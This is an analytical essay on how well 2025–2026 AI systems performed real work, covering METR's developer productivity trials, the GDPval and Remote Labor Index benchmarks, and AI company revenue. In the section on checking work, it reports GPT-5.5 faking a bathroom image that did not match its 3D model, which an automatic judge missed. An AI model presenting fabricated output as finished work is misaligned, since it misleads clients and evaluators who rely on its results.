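The most careful measurement from 2025 found that AI made work slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large public software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

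Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers could leave the AI off, so anyone who judged its benefit correctly would have lost no time. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues also found that the slowdown was larger on jobs the developers knew well. In the formula, experts on familiar code have a small T, and a model that lacks their unwritten knowledge of the project has a low p. This was a hard setting for AI, and Becker and colleagues caution that newcomers to a project, or people starting one, might well have saved time.

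The trial also suggests why benchmark scores could overstate usefulness. In preliminary tests on several of these projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a job right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Much of that work would pass automatic tests, but the project's maintainers would send it back. A later note, linked from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), found that many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the real projects.

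### The second trial and its missing tasks

A single trial measures the effect of AI at one time, so it can't show whether that effect was growing. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
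| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer results rules out zero effect. But if these are the usual 95% ranges and the two results are independent, the change from +19% to −18% is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Part of the change may come from differences between the ten who returned and the six who did not.

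METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

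*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. The developer who gained the most was 25% faster. These differences fit METR's suspicion that the experiment missed some of the benefit, but no reanalysis can recover tasks that developers never submitted.

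The refusals show that developers valued the tools much more by late 2025, but they don't prove that the tools saved time. Developers in the first trial were wrong about that even after weeks of use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) states that the average business user of ChatGPT reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, but these users may also be mistaken.

Faster coding can also leave other people with more to check. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers collected by the company Faros AI. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. More bugs per developer are to be expected when each developer writes more code. The rise in incidents per change is more worrying, because it suggests that the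 average change had become riskier. The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of productivity, even when it rises as sharply as it did at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa, 2026).

### Paid projects and office tasks

Two benchmarks use work that people are paid to do, and both have scores from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, floor plans and product designs. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the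 freelancer's.

The table gives scores for three OpenAI models. The GDPval scores come from OpenAI, except for GPT-5's, which comes from *GPT-5.2*, a summary by the software vendor gaga.art. The freelance scores come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Model | Release | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
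| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the freelance projects, 15.8%. The best score when the benchmark came out in October 2025 was 2.5%.

Models clearly improved on both benchmarks, but progress seemed to slow on GDPval and speed up on the freelance projects. Because percentages move slowly near 0% and 100%, the odds of success give a fairer comparison. On GDPval, the odds rose 3.8-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and 2.3-fold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, each over about four months. On the freelance projects, they rose 1.5-fold and then 2.6-fold. The freelance figures rest on just 4, 6 and 15 accepted projects, so the apparent acceleration could easily be noise.

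Better testing conditions also raised the later freelance scores. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The newest models shared most of these advantages, but Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, at 8.3%. Better conditions therefore can't explain the whole rise, although Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8.

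These limits allow a rough test of whether the agents were worth using. Manus, the best agent of October 2025, completed projects worth $1,720. At the limit of $30 per project, trying it on all 240 projects would have cost up to $7,200. If Opus 4.8's successes were of average value, they were worth about $12,000, equal to its maximum cost. On the same assumption, Fable 5's were worth about $23,000, and its maximum cost was $36,000. Actual spending was probably lower, but the successes may also have been worth less than average, as Manus's were, and the calculation leaves out the client's time for checking. Agents were probably well short of being worth using for this work in 2025 and somewhere near that point by mid-2026.

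GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons but satisfied hardly any freelance clients. GDPval tasks come with all the necessary information and mostly require text or office documents. They take people about 7 hours on average, compared with 29 for the freelance projects. Length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though, because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on such benchmarks rise, though mainly as help with separate tasks. Workers would then spend more of their time delegating and checking.

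OpenAI has since moved to a harder version of GDPval. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on that version in November. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so this result can't extend the trend in the table.

### What revenue can show

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. The 2025 figure matches the almost fivefold rise that respondents to the AI 2025 survey had underestimated.

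This is acceleration even on a logarithmic scale, because the doubling time fell from about 7 months to 5 and then to 4. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and a total's growth rate can rise even when each part grows at a constant rate. The next table shows this with two invented companies.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, growing 3.5-fold a year | 90 | 315 | 1,103 | 3,859 |
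| Small company, growing 10-fold a year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100 | 415 | 2,103 | 13,859 |
| Growth of the total | | 4.2-fold | 5.1-fold | 6.6-fold |

The changing mix could explain much of the increase from 2024 to 2025, but it can't fully explain the increase in early 2026, when Anthropic's own revenue roughly tripled in three months. Todd doubts that such growth could last, because there were not enough chips to meet that much demand.

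Even a real acceleration in revenue may not come from faster progress in AI. Revenue is the number of customers multiplied by how much each one uses and by the price. If twice as many customers each use 50% more at a price 57% higher, revenue grows 4.7-fold. Better models can raise all three, but a sales campaign, a more convenient product or a shortage of computing power can also raise revenue. Customers may also take a year to adopt a model that was already good enough, so this year's revenue may reflect last year's progress. And if models become good enough for customers to use on many tasks at about the same time, revenue will jump even though ability is improving steadily.

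Todd argues that competition from free models keeps prices below what AI is worth to customers, so revenue should understate its value. METR's first trial gives some reason for caution, because many developers kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may be worth paying for even if it saves no time. Revenue is good evidence that customers found AI much more valuable in 2025 and strong evidence against the claim that progress had stopped, but it is poor evidence about whether capabilities were accelerating.

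### Why programming was ahead

Programming was among the first kinds of work in which AI became widely useful. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that in autumn 2025, experts on the GDPval benchmark usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of human software developers. Models did worse in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on working out what a client really wants.

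AI may have done better at programming than at other work because companies trained heavily for it and because programs are unusually easy to check. These explanations are hard to separate, because the automatic tests that companies use in training also help the model and its user find mistakes later. Architecture has neither advantage. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents failed at architecture, games and websites because they couldn't inspect and correct what they had made. Adding a critic improved the results, which suggests that poor checking was part of the problem.

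Checking such work is hard for other AI systems too. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened its 3D model could see that the two didn't match.

The successes outside programming fit a mix of the two explanations. Agents did well at making logos, sound effects and reports. A client can judge some of these in seconds, though a program can't easily grade them, so quick checks by people may be enough to make AI useful without automatic tests. But companies had also trained image generators and writing models for years, so training could still be the cause.

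The best evidence that checking matters separately from practice comes from within programming. Models brought the same coding practice to benchmarks and to the projects in METR's first trial, yet they scored well on the benchmarks and slowed down the experts in the trial. Much of what the experts cared about was not in any automatic test. According to Dubach, 66% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration. Such answers are especially hard to check because the mistakes are easy to miss.
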